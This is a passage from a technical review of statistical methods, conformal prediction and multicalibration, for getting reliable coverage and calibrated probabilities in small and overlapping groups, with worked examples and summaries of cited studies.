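3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold for each cluster from all its classes together.

A class with too few examples to compute its quantiles joins no cluster and gets the shared threshold. At a 90% target, this happens if the class has fewer than nine examples in the first part.

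On ImageNet with an average of 20 calibration examples per class, clustering missed the target by 3.9 percentage points in a typical class, compared with 5.2 for a single shared threshold and 5.4 for a separate threshold for each class. The average prediction set contained 2.7 labels with clustering, 1.9 with the shared threshold and 23 with separate thresholds. At 75 examples per class, separate thresholds were as accurate as clustering, but their sets were still larger. Ding and colleagues recommend the shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, clustering at around 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once even the rarest class has about 100.

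The proven guarantee covers each cluster as a whole. To extend it to a single class, Ding and colleagues assume that the score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε, measured as the largest vertical distance between their cumulative curves. Coverage in each class is then at least 1−α−ε. But nobody knows ε, and a small class has too little data to estimate it. With 20 examples, a 95% confidence band around a cumulative curve extends about 0.29 in each direction, so the data could not distinguish a harmless difference from one that reduces coverage from 90% to 70%.

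Later work found that clustering often doesn't help rare classes. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that clustering still requires splitting the calibration set and estimating a threshold for each part, which is hardest when the data are very unbalanced. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* adds that the rarest classes fall back on the shared threshold.

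That paper offers two alternatives. The first divides the classifier's probability for each class by how common the class is, so a rare plant needs a smaller probability to enter the set. This keeps marginal coverage at 1−α while aiming for high average coverage across classes, with rare and common classes counted equally, though coverage can still be low for a few classes. The second mixes shared and separate thresholds, as Rafe and Das's method does, but with a fixed weight. The paper proves only that this method's marginal coverage is at least 1−2α, although it stayed close to 1−α in tests.

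Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, 2026) combine a few local labels with data from many other groups. They treat the group of interest as one more random draw from a population of groups, such as districts or hospitals. They use half of the local labels to shift the model's predictions towards the group's own average, and do the same for each comparison group. The calibration then uses the remaining local scores and the other groups' scores, with equal total weight for each group. Because the group of interest is only partly observed, the method assigns it the size of a randomly chosen comparison group and treats its missing scores as infinite.

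They tested this on the incomes of recent immigrants in full-time work in California, with 20 comparison districts in each trial and a 90% coverage target. Without local labels, the average interval was about $523,000 wide. Five local labels reduced it to $316,000, and twenty reduced it to $175,000, with coverage of 93.8%. Conformal prediction within the district alone gave infinite intervals with fifteen labels or fewer, because it used half of them for training. With twenty labels, its average interval was $211,000 wide.

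This is a large gain, but the guarantee is for a district drawn at random. It averages over districts, so it can hold even when one particular district has poor coverage. It also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to how its members behave. Both assumptions are reasonable for one more district in a survey, but much harder to defend for a minority that someone has singled out because the system may work worse for it.

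### Checking coverage in a small group

An auditor can check any of these methods on fresh cases from the group. If the cases are independent, the number covered follows a binomial distribution. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses that distribution exactly, because the usual approximation is poor when coverage is close to 100%. If 43 of 45 cases (95.6%) are covered, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99.5%, so 45 cases are too few to distinguish a system that meets a 95% target from one that misses it by 10 points.

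Estimating a coverage of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 150 test cases. If the group makes up 1% of the population, finding that many takes about 15,000 random draws. Confirming only that coverage is above 90% can take fewer cases. If 29 test cases contain no misses, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is, by the same calculation as for the tolerance limit. However, a system with a true coverage of 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 180 cases and can allow up to 11 misses.

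These cases have to be separate from the calibration set, so each scarce label used for testing is one fewer for calibration. Suppose a team has 58 labels for a group and uses 29 to set a tolerance limit and 29 to test it. The test shows no misses only if the largest of the 58 scores is in the calibration half, and the chance of that is one in two even when every assumption holds.

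## Prediction sets for many overlapping groups

A 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three groups that a hospital might want to protect. If the hospital has calibrated its prediction sets separately for women, people with diabetes and people over 65, it has three thresholds for her and no rule for choosing among them.

It could split its patients into every combination of memberships, so that the groups no longer overlap. But Aldirawi and Guo (2026) point out in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that m overlapping groups can create 2^m such cells. Ten groups can create 1,024 cells, which at a 90% target would need 9,216 labels even if the labels were spread evenly.

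The hospital could also use the largest of the three thresholds, which is the modified split conformal method that Barber and colleagues analysed. It guarantees coverage of at least 1−α in every group, because nobody's threshold is lower than the one their group requires. But groups with small errors get needlessly large sets whenever their members also belong to a group with large errors. Aldirawi and Guo extend this approach to other kinds of loss and compare it with calibrating the combined sets directly; neither always gives smaller sets.

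### One regression for all groups

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès replace the single threshold with one that depends on a person's groups G₁ to G_K:

t(x) = β₁·1{x in G₁} + … + β_K·1{x in G_K}.

Each group contributes a fixed amount, and a person's threshold is the sum of the amounts for their groups. One of the groups can be the whole population, which adds marginal coverage to the guarantee. Quantile regression chooses the amounts by minimising the total pinball loss. For a score s and a threshold t, this loss is

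(1−α)(s − t) if s ≥ t, and α(t − s) if s < t.

With a 90% target, a score one unit above the threshold adds 0.9 to the loss, and a score one unit below adds 0.1. Suppose first that everyone shares one threshold. Raising it slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for every score above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for every score below it. These effects balance when nine scores lie below the threshold for each one above, so the loss is smallest when 90% of scores fall below the threshold.

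With several groups, raising β₁ raises the threshold only for members of G₁. At the minimum, the resulting decreases and increases in loss must therefore balance within G₁, so 90% of its scores are at or below their thresholds. The same is true of every other group, however much the groups overlap.

This applies only to people in the regression, so the method includes the new person too. For each candidate answer y, it adds the new person to the n calibration examples with the score y would give, refits the regression, and keeps y if that score is at or below the fitted threshold. When y is the true answer, the regression treats all n+1 people alike. A new member of G₁ is then equally likely to be any of the group's members in the regression, at least 90% of whom are covered.

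Coverage can exceed the target because some scores lie exactly on their fitted thresholds and count as covered. With K adjustable amounts and continuously distributed scores, at most K scores can do so, while a group of share π has about (n+1)π members in the regression. This gives

1−α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1−α + K/((n+1)π).

With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration examples and π = 0.05, coverage is at most 4 percentage points too high. With 1,000 examples, the bound allows an excess of 40 points, so it doesn't rule out uninformative sets. A randomised version of the method randomly leaves out some borderline answers and achieves coverage of exactly 1−α in every group.

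Even with a shared regression, each group still needs at least nine labels at a 90% target. At most a tenth of a group's members in the regression can lie above their thresholds. With eight labels plus the new person, a tenth is less than one member, so nobody can lie above. Without randomisation, the prediction set then contains every answer.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a hospital forecasts how long patients will stay, the score is the error in days, and the target coverage is 80%. The regression includes 15 patients, one of them new. All have diabetes, heart disease or both, with ten having diabetes and ten having heart disease. The table shows the thresholds that three methods would give, with the number of patients covered in brackets.

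| Patients | Errors (days) | Largest threshold | Regression on two groups | Regression with "both" as a third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 (5 of 5) | 3 (3 of 5) | 4 (4 of 5) |
| Heart disease only | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 (3 of 5) | 6 (3 of 5) | 8 (4 of 5) |
| Both | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 (5 of 5) | 9 (5 of 5) | 6 (4 of 5) |

The largest-threshold rule covers eight of the ten heart patients but all ten diabetics, which is more than necessary. The regression on two groups covers exactly eight of ten in each group. Raising the amount for diabetes slightly would increase the loss by 0.2 per unit for each of the eight covered diabetics and reduce it by 0.8 per unit for each of the two missed ones. Both effects total 1.6 per unit, so they cancel.

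The regression achieves this by covering patients unevenly. It gives patients with both conditions the sum of the two amounts, 9 days, which covers all of them, but it covers only 60% of patients with a single condition. The guarantee applies to each listed group as a whole, not to the intersections or the rest of each group. Adding "both" as a third group solves the problem here, but every added group increases K and loosens the upper bound for all groups.

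### Computation and evidence

Refitting the regression for every candidate answer would be slow. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès prove that if the method accepts an answer with some score, it also accepts every answer with a lower score, so a computer only has to search for the cut-off score. Most of the computation is in a single regression on the calibration set, and each new person then needs only a quick update.

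The regression can also include numerical features. In a test on predicting violent crime rates, which used 650 communities for calibration, split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average, but not when the team weighted communities by the share of residents in each of four racial categories. Including these shares in the regression brought coverage to the target under every weighting. The team also added a more flexible term for features such as age and income. The method can't guarantee exact coverage for such a term, but it can estimate the shortfall, and its estimates correctly showed that coverage was too low in older communities.

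In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) also found that this method gave accurate group coverage and that split conformal prediction did worse. On the Alzheimer's records in the previous section, the method gave the rare clinical groups wider bands than pooling did. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) adapt the approach to generated text in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. Kandinsky conformal prediction, covered in a later section, extends it to other kinds of group.

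### Correcting the worst-covered group

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms. BatchGCP fits the quantile regression above without the new person. BatchMVP aims for a stronger property called multivalid coverage, which means that coverage is close to 1−α among members of a group who receive the same threshold. This rules out returning every answer for nine tenths of a group and an empty set for the rest.

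BatchMVP starts from any rule that assigns thresholds and corrects it repeatedly.

1. Round all thresholds to a fixed grid of values.
2. For each pair of a group and a threshold value, measure coverage among the people who belong to both. Square the difference from the target and multiply it by the pair's share of the population.
3. Take the pair with the largest result and shift its threshold to bring coverage as close to the target as the grid allows.
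4. Repeat until the results for each group add up to no more than a tolerance ε.

A correction for women can move coverage for diabetics away from its target, but Jung and colleagues prove that the procedure stops after a limited number of corrections. Each correction lowers the total pinball loss by at least a fixed amount, and the loss can't fall below zero. The proof assumes that the scores don't bunch together too closely.

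When the algorithm stops, coverage in each pair differs from the target by at most √(ε/the pair's share of the population). With ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 2 percentage points for a pair with 25% of the population, 10 points for one with 1%, and 32 points for one with 0.1%. Jung and colleagues argue that any definition that can be met with finite data must allow larger errors for rarer groups.

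These figures describe coverage on the data used for the corrections, and applying them to new people adds further error. The worst-case theorem for this step is impractical because it requires about 9 × 10¹⁸ calibration examples for 20 groups and ε = 0.01, even with the most favourable smoothness possible. A more practical version uses the number of corrections actually made. This number was small in the experiments, at about 46 on average in a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and about 11 on census data from California.

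In the simulation, with 15,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group and BatchMVP's was within about one point. The largest-threshold rule covered nearly every group too often. When predicting income from census data, both algorithms were again close to the target for groups defined by race and sex. BatchGCP was slightly better on group coverage and BatchMVP on coverage at each threshold. However, the researchers left out the four race categories with the least data, so the experiment doesn't show how well either algorithm works for the rarest groups.

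When a group has too few labels, the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès returns every possible answer, which is useless but can't be mistaken for a confident prediction. BatchMVP instead gives a finite threshold whose coverage may be far from the target, and the user can't tell this from the prediction set alone.

### Coverage for one calibration sample

The guarantee of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès holds on average over calibration samples. Duchi notes that methods that refit for each new person can't in general guarantee good coverage for the particular calibration sample in hand. BatchGCP, which fits its thresholds once, can guarantee this. Jung and colleagues proved such a guarantee under a smoothness assumption, but with an error that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Duchi removed the assumption and proved the nearly optimal bound in Section 2, which shrinks faster.

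BatchGCP still tends to cover too few people, because its regression partly fits chance patterns in the calibration scores that don't carry over to new people. Duchi finds that with d groups and n calibration examples, this shortfall appears to scale with √(d/n), whereas including the new person in the regression gives errors of order d/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels with BatchGCP, but only twice as many when the new person is included. In simulations by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, the shortfall was already noticeable with 5 to 10 parameters per 100 calibration examples. A hospital with 20 groups and 400 labels would be in that range.

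With plenty of data, the two versions have similar coverage. Duchi tested both on photographs in 100 classes, with 10,000 images for calibration and ten random features in the regression. On slices containing a fifth of the test images, both had coverage close to 90%, and their coverage varied less between slices than it did with a single threshold. Over all images, coverage was slightly below target for the version without the new image and slightly above for the version with it. The version without the new image was about 8,000 times faster.

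With a single threshold, an engineer corrects the shortfall by taking a slightly higher-ranked score. Duchi left open how to do the same for a regression and suggested leaving out one example at a time. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) developed corrections of this kind in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*. They use numbers the fit already produces to estimate how often the regression would cover an example it had not seen, then adjust the thresholds. Their proofs apply as the sample size and the number of features grow together, so they don't provide an exact guarantee for small samples.

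Deng and colleagues calibrate each group separately instead of using the regression, and then use further labelled data to learn which group's prediction set to give each person. The extra error in a group depends on how many labels the group has and only on the logarithm of the number of groups, which helps when there are many groups. The guarantee limits how often the sets miss the true answer, but not how large they are.

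### Letting the data choose the group

All these methods protect every group on the list, including groups that split conformal prediction already covers well. In *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, Zhou and Sesia (2024) try to protect only the groups that need it. The user lists attributes such as race, sex and age band, and the method selects at most one of them for each new person.

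1. Choose a possible answer y and add the new person to the calibration set as if y were true.
2. For each person in this enlarged set, calibrate on everybody else and record whether the prediction set misses that person's answer.
3. Find the attribute whose worst-off group has the highest miss rate. Select it if a statistical test suggests that this rate is above α, and otherwise select nothing.
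4. Repeat for every possible answer.
5. Combine the ordinary prediction set with the sets calibrated on people who share the new person's value of each selected attribute.

This method avoids the problem with defining groups after inspecting the errors (Section 2) by choosing an attribute from a short list, treating the new person like everyone else during selection, and never returning a smaller set than the ordinary one. Zhou and Sesia prove coverage of at least 1−α within the group defined by the selected attribute, where an attribute counts as selected only if the method chooses it for every possible answer y. If the method selects nothing, the guarantee is only marginal.

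In a simulated medical example, women had few samples and a high miss rate. Ordinary prediction sets missed the true diagnosis for two example patients, and calibrating separately for every combination of race, sex and age gave sets too large to be informative. The adaptive method selected sex as the attribute to calibrate by and returned small sets that contained the true diagnosis.

Very rare groups are the hardest to detect this way. If the sets miss two of a group's ten labelled members, the observed miss rate is 20%. But a group with a true miss rate of 10% would have two or more misses 26% of the time, so the test will often select nothing.

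Selecting one attribute at a time can also miss problems that appear only when attributes are combined. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, give the example of a classifier that fails for white women and Black men. The errors balance out within each race and each sex, so checking either attribute alone doesn't reveal the problem. They train a neural network to find the group with the lowest coverage, however complicated its definition, and add prediction sets calibrated on that group. The network can only choose groups above a minimum share of the calibration data, because coverage estimates for smaller groups would be unreliable, so it cannot select rare groups.

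### Equal coverage or equal set sizes

When a group is harder to predict, raising its coverage to the target makes its prediction sets larger. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, study whether groups can have both equal coverage and equal average set size. They assume that the model and score are fixed, that there is enough data to ignore sampling error, and that each group can have its own threshold.

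With one shared threshold, coverage above the target in some groups offsets coverage below it in others. Giving each group its own threshold removes this difference in coverage but creates a difference in set size. Gao and colleagues prove that set sizes cannot be equal when every group has exact coverage, provided that the groups needing a higher threshold than some reference group would have larger sets than it even at its threshold. Conversely, if two groups have the same average set size, and that size lies strictly between the average sizes they need for 90% coverage, then under mild smoothness conditions one group's coverage must be above 90% and the other's below.

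If the errors in two groups follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2, intervals with 90% coverage have lengths of 3.3 and 6.6. If both groups instead get intervals of the average length, 4.9, coverage is 98.6% in the easier group and 78.3% in the harder one.

The conflict applies only to *exact* coverage. If the goal is at least 90% coverage, both groups can meet it with intervals of length 6.6, but the easier group then has 99.9% coverage and intervals twice as long as it needs. A model that predicted both groups equally well would remove the conflict, but Gao and colleagues hold the model fixed.

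Larger sets may or may not help the harder group. *With Malice Towards None* (2019), which introduced equal coverage as a fairness standard, argues that a long interval honestly shows how little the model can predict about someone, and that unequal lengths between groups should motivate the user to collect more data.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* tested how prediction sets affect people's decisions. In pre-registered randomised trials on three tasks, paid volunteers chose one answer, either without help or with a model's prediction sets, which had either marginal coverage or equal coverage across groups. The sets improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and the improvement was more uneven with equal coverage than with marginal coverage. The researchers think this is because small sets help people more than large ones, and equal coverage makes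 the sets smaller for easy groups and larger for hard ones. They recommend equalising set size instead.

The experiment is good evidence that equal coverage need not produce equal benefits. But the volunteers had to choose a single answer, whereas a doctor who sees five possible diagnoses can order another test, and a long list may prompt the doctor to do so. Equalising size can also make the stated coverage wrong for a group, which accuracy in a forced choice doesn't measure. In the bell-curve example, the harder group would receive intervals labelled 90% that contain the truth only 78% of the time.

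Other definitions of fairness lead to further conflicts. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) defines fairness as equal coverage among people with the same true outcome, such as men and women who really earn $50,000. It finds that this is generally incompatible with equal coverage between men and women overall. An institution therefore has to choose which differences matter for the decision at hand, and it can make that choice visible by publishing each group's coverage and average set size.

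## Calibrated probabilities for many groups

A prediction set shows which answers are plausible, but a doctor deciding whether to treat someone may need a probability. As Section 1 showed, calibrated probabilities can be right on average but badly wrong for a small group. To prevent this, *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection.

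### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Let f(X) be the probability that a system reports for a yes-or-no outcome Y. The system is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X in g) = p

for every group g in the collection and every value p that it reports. The groups can overlap, and one of them can be the whole population.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition. It requires only that the average prediction in each group equals the frequency of the outcome there:

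E[f(X) | X in g] = P(Y = 1 | X in g).

Multicalibration rules out some errors that multiaccuracy allows. Suppose a system reports 90% for half of a group and 10% for the other half, when the true frequencies are 70% and 30%. The average prediction and the overall frequency are both 50%, so the system is multiaccurate for this group. But every report is wrong by 20 points, and a doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 80% would treat half the group by mistake.

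How much multicalibration achieves depends on the groups. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system that reports the overall frequency for everyone can be almost multicalibrated for a very large number of randomly chosen groups, because each has about the same frequency as the population. The paper also adopts a broader definition from earlier work, which replaces the groups with a class of models, such as decision trees. Under a mild condition on the class, a system is multicalibrated exactly when no model in the class has a lower squared error than the system on any set of people who receive the same prediction.

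### Correcting one cell at a time

The standard algorithm starts with an existing model and corrects, or patches, its predictions using labelled examples.

1. Round all predictions to a grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. Call the people who belong to one group and receive one predicted value a cell. In each cell, compare the predicted value with the observed frequency of the outcome.
3. If all the gaps are small enough, stop. Otherwise pick a cell with a large gap and change its prediction to the observed frequency.
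4. Repeat from step 2 with the new predictions.

BatchMVP, in the previous section, does the same with thresholds for prediction sets.

Suppose a cell contains 2% of the population. For each person in it, the system reports a 0.70 probability that its answer is right, but only 55% of its answers are right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean squared error in the cell is 0.55 × 0.30² + 0.45 × 0.70² = 0.27. If the algorithm changes the prediction to 0.55, the error falls to 0.55 × 0.45² + 0.45 × 0.55² = 0.2475. The difference is 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 gap between the two predictions. Over the whole population, this change lowers the mean squared error by 0.02 × 0.15² = 0.00045.

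The patch can also cause new errors. If many people in the cell are women, predictions of 0.55 may now be wrong for women as a group, and the algorithm will have to correct them later. But it can't keep patching forever, because every patch lowers the mean squared error over the whole population, and that error can't fall below zero. If the error starts at 0.20 and each patch removes at least 0.00045, the algorithm stops after at most 444 patches.

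*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives a general limit on the number of rounds. Its version weights each cell's squared gap by the cell's share of the population and stops when the weighted squared gaps in every group sum to less than a tolerance ε. With a grid spacing of ε, each round lowers the mean squared error by at least ε²/4 even after rounding, so there are at most 4/ε² rounds, or 40,000 when ε = 0.01.

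This argument applies to the examples used for patching. In a sample of 1,000 people, the cell in the example would contain about 20 people, and an observed frequency of 55% would have a standard error of 11 points. Much of the 15-point gap could be due to chance, and correcting for it could make predictions worse for new people.

### How much error a rare group may have

The stopping rule allows larger errors in smaller groups. A group's total is its share of the population, π, times its mean squared calibration error. With a tolerance of 0.001, that mean squared error can therefore be as high as 0.001/π. For a group with half the population, the limit is 0.002, which corresponds to an error of about 0.045 in probability. For a group with 1% of the population, the limit is 0.1, which corresponds to an error of about 0.32. The system could report 80% to members of the smaller group when it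 is right only 48% of the time, and still meet the definition.

Other definitions treat group size differently. The table compares the errors they allow when each tolerance caps the error over the whole population at 0.032, the square root of 0.001. It does not distinguish between definitions that limit the error at each predicted value separately and those that add up the errors across values.

| What the definition limits | 50% group | 10% group | 1% group |
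|---|---|---|---|
| Error within each group | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| π × squared error | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| π × error | 0.063 | 0.32 | No limit |

The last row is a common choice in theoretical work. The definition used by Globus-Harris and colleagues has the same effect when a group's members are spread evenly over the predicted values, because it squares both the group's share and the gap. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) achieves the scaling in the middle row using a number of labels that grows like ε⁻⁴ as the tolerance ε falls.

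Hebert-Johnson and colleagues chose the first row, with the same tolerance for every group above a minimum share. Their definition also lets the algorithm ignore a small fraction of each group. According to the preprint, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the number of labels needed for K groups with a minimum share of π grows like

log K / (ε^(11/2) π^(3/2)).

Lowering the minimum share from 10% to 1% multiplies this by 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Adding more groups increases it only slightly.

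Better algorithms have reduced these exponents, but some of the data requirement is unavoidable. Estimating a frequency near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 labels. If a system reports ten different values, checking all ten in one group takes about 3,850 labeled members of that group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, finding that many members takes about 385,000 random draws.

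The reason for weighting by group share is therefore statistical. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) notes that without this weighting, a tiny group that no realistic sample would reveal could determine the whole result. But the reported ε alone isn't enough for someone who has to vouch for the probabilities given to a rare group. They also need to know how the definition weights groups, so they can convert ε into the error it allows in that group.

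### How many examples multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how fast the number of examples must grow as the allowed error ε shrinks. It defines error as in the last row of the table, summing the absolute gaps across predicted values for each group and taking the largest sum. Multicalibration needs about ε⁻³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about ε⁻² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples instead of four times as many. With error measured the same way, the original algorithm needed about ε⁻⁷.

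Ordinary calibration needs fewer examples than multicalibration because a system can achieve it by estimating one number, the overall frequency, and reporting it for everyone. A multicalibrated system may need many different predicted values. If it uses m values, rounding causes an error of about 1/m, and estimating them from n examples adds about √(m/n). These errors are equal when m = n^(1/3), which makes each about n^(−1/3), so an error of ε requires about ε⁻³ examples.

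To show that no method can do better, the paper constructs a difficult case with m possible inputs arranged in a line, where m is about 1/ε. The true probability rises in steps from left to right, and a hidden pattern shifts the steps up or down by about 1/m.

Because the staircase rises, each prediction is too high for inputs to the left of some point and too low for those to the right. Any prediction error therefore shows up as a calibration error on groups that approximate "everyone to the left of this point", so a multicalibrated system has to predict well enough to reveal the hidden pattern. Detecting a shift of 1/m in a probability takes about m² examples, and there are m steps, so the total is about m³, or ε⁻³.

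The result depends on how many groups there are. The difficult case needs only a few, but their number must grow, though slowly, as ε falls. If the number of groups is fixed at K, they divide the population into at most 2^K combinations, and a system can report the observed frequency in each one. This takes about 2^K × ε⁻² examples, which is fewer than ε⁻³ for up to six groups when ε = 0.01 and constants are ignored.

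Rare groups make the worst-case requirement very large. An error of 5 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of the population corresponds to ε = 0.0005, so ε⁻³ is 8 billion. The theorem leaves out constants and describes the hardest case, so this figure doesn't estimate how many labels are needed in practice. If only one such group matters, ordinary calibration within it needs on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 of its members. Much of the worst-case requirement comes from protecting many overlapping groups at once.

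The strongest known guarantees are for randomised systems, which can give different probabilities to two people with identical records. The lower bound applies to these systems too. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound with the same exponent for forecasts made one at a time, when an adversary can choose the data. Ordinary calibration, in contrast, is harder in that setting than with a fixed sample.

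Some applications need more than the probability of one outcome. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that forecasts the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of a patient's length of stay. Variance is defined relative to the mean, and skewness relative to both the mean and the variance.

Variance can't always be multicalibrated by itself. Suppose one type of patient always stays one day, another always stays two, and the two types are equally common. The variance is zero within each type, so calibration for each type requires a prediction of zero for everyone. But the variance among everyone who receives this prediction is 1/4, so the system isn't calibrated for the whole population. Predicting the mean as well solves the problem, because the two types then receive different predictions.

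For k linked quantities, with k at least 2, Lu and colleagues prove that the number of examples required grows like 1/ε^(k+2), again ignoring logarithmic factors, so each additional quantity multiplies it by about 1/ε. The exponent is 4 for a mean and a mean absolute deviation, and 5 for a mean, variance and skewness.

### When correcting a model helps

Many models are already close to multicalibrated before any correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets (five tabular, two text and two image), each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the results with the original models and with standard recalibration methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a single rising step function from scores to observed frequencies for everyone.

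On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and random forests, usually gained little or nothing. Poorly calibrated models gained more, but isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much. The table shows the worst group's calibration error on a dataset of medical visits, after the team selected the best settings for patching.

| Model | Original | Isotonic regression | Patching |
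|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

The last column is the same for every model, and so is the accuracy after patching, 83.5%. This suggests that the corrected predictions no longer depended on the original model. About 83% of people in this dataset have the more common outcome, so always guessing that outcome would be almost as accurate. Patching appears to have improved the worst models here by replacing their predictions with nearly constant ones.

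Results were better for images and text. Patching reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. For a model that classifies online comments, patching reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

Patching also needs fresh examples, because a neural network often fits its training examples so closely that it looks multicalibrated on them. Setting these examples aside leaves fewer for training. In a test on mortgage applications, reducing the worst group's error lowered accuracy by about 2%. Hansen and colleagues also found the algorithms very sensitive to their settings, and recommend trying standard recalibration first.

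The results of standard recalibration still need checking in each group. In a test on census data in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression reduced the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, increased it to 0.41.

Larger tests at Meta gave more favourable results. In *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), the user lists features, such as age and country, instead of defining groups. The method then trains a series of small decision trees to correct the model, using both the features and the model's current prediction as inputs. A tree can therefore find people under 25 with a prediction above 0.8 and correct their predictions together. The method repeats this with the corrected predictions and stops when the error on held-out data begins to rise. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient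 Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds, and confirms that stopping early is necessary.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by an average of 56% across a large collection of groups that nobody had specified in advance. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and the original patching algorithm by 1%. On a short list of specified groups, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the patching algorithm. Tax and colleagues say this contradicts Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce predictive performance.

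Differences in measurement, dataset size and starting model help reconcile the two studies. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the error that chance would typically produce in a group that size, so their measure reflects how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. The same 5-point error counts ten times as much in a group a hundred times larger. Their largest datasets had 3.2 million people, while Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset had about 200,000. On Tax and colleagues' smaller datasets, the gains were only 4% with 30,000 people and 3% with 11,000. Part of the gain also probably came from adding a better model, because decision trees can learn many patterns that the starting model, logistic regression, misses.

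Tax and colleagues also tested MCGrad on 147 models in use at Meta. It outperformed Platt scaling in 24 of 27 live comparisons. It also improved overall calibration for 86% of the other 120 models, typically halving the error. This is strong evidence that the method is practical and usually improves predictions. But the production tests measured only predictive performance and overall calibration, so we can't tell from them whether rare groups benefited.

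### Measuring the distance from multicalibration

An auditor might want to know how much a system's predictions would have to change to become multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues define this distance as the smallest average change that gives perfect calibration in every group. They prove that in some cases no amount of data is enough to estimate it.

The example has three equally common types of people, A, B and C. The true probabilities are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 + a for C, where a is zero or a small positive number. One group contains A and B, and the other contains B and C. The system reports 0.5 for everyone.

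If a is zero, the true frequency is 0.5 in both groups, so the system is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is 0. If a is even slightly above zero, the frequency in the second group is 0.5 + a/2. A system that gives B and C the same prediction must then predict 0.5 + a/2 for both, while one that gives A and B the same prediction must predict 0.5. Since B can't receive both values, the only perfectly multicalibrated system is the one that predicts the true probabilities. These differ from 0.5 by at least 0.3 for every type, so the distance jumps from 0 to more than 0.3. No finite sample can distinguish a = 0 from every tiny positive value of a.

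The usual approach, measuring calibration in each group, avoids this problem. In the example, the second group's error is only a/2, and an auditor with enough labels can estimate it to any desired accuracy. But even when every group's error is small, making the system perfectly multicalibrated may require a large change to its predictions. Derhake and colleagues construct a case in which even halving the worst group's error, weighted by group share, requires a large change.

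They propose measuring the distance to a system that is also calibrated in every intersection of groups. In the example, this adds type B as a group. The distance is then at least 0.3 whether or not a is zero, so the jump disappears. This measure is practical when there are few groups, or when most people belong to a few combinations of them. In general, the number of combinations can double with each added group, and the number of examples needed can grow just as fast.

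Even when an auditor can estimate this distance, it is a poor guide to errors in very rare combinations, because it weights each combination by its share of the population. For example, the distance can be 0.01 even if a system reports a 100% probability for everyone in a combination that makes up 1% of the population and the outcome never occurs there.

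## Groups that nobody has labelled

The methods described so far only work if we know who belongs to each group, and often we don't. A hospital may have recorded ethnicity for its calibration patients but not ask new patients about it. Another may have only a guess based on names and addresses. Some groups, such as carriers of an undiscovered gene variant, can't be labelled because nobody knows they exist.

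### Membership known only during calibration

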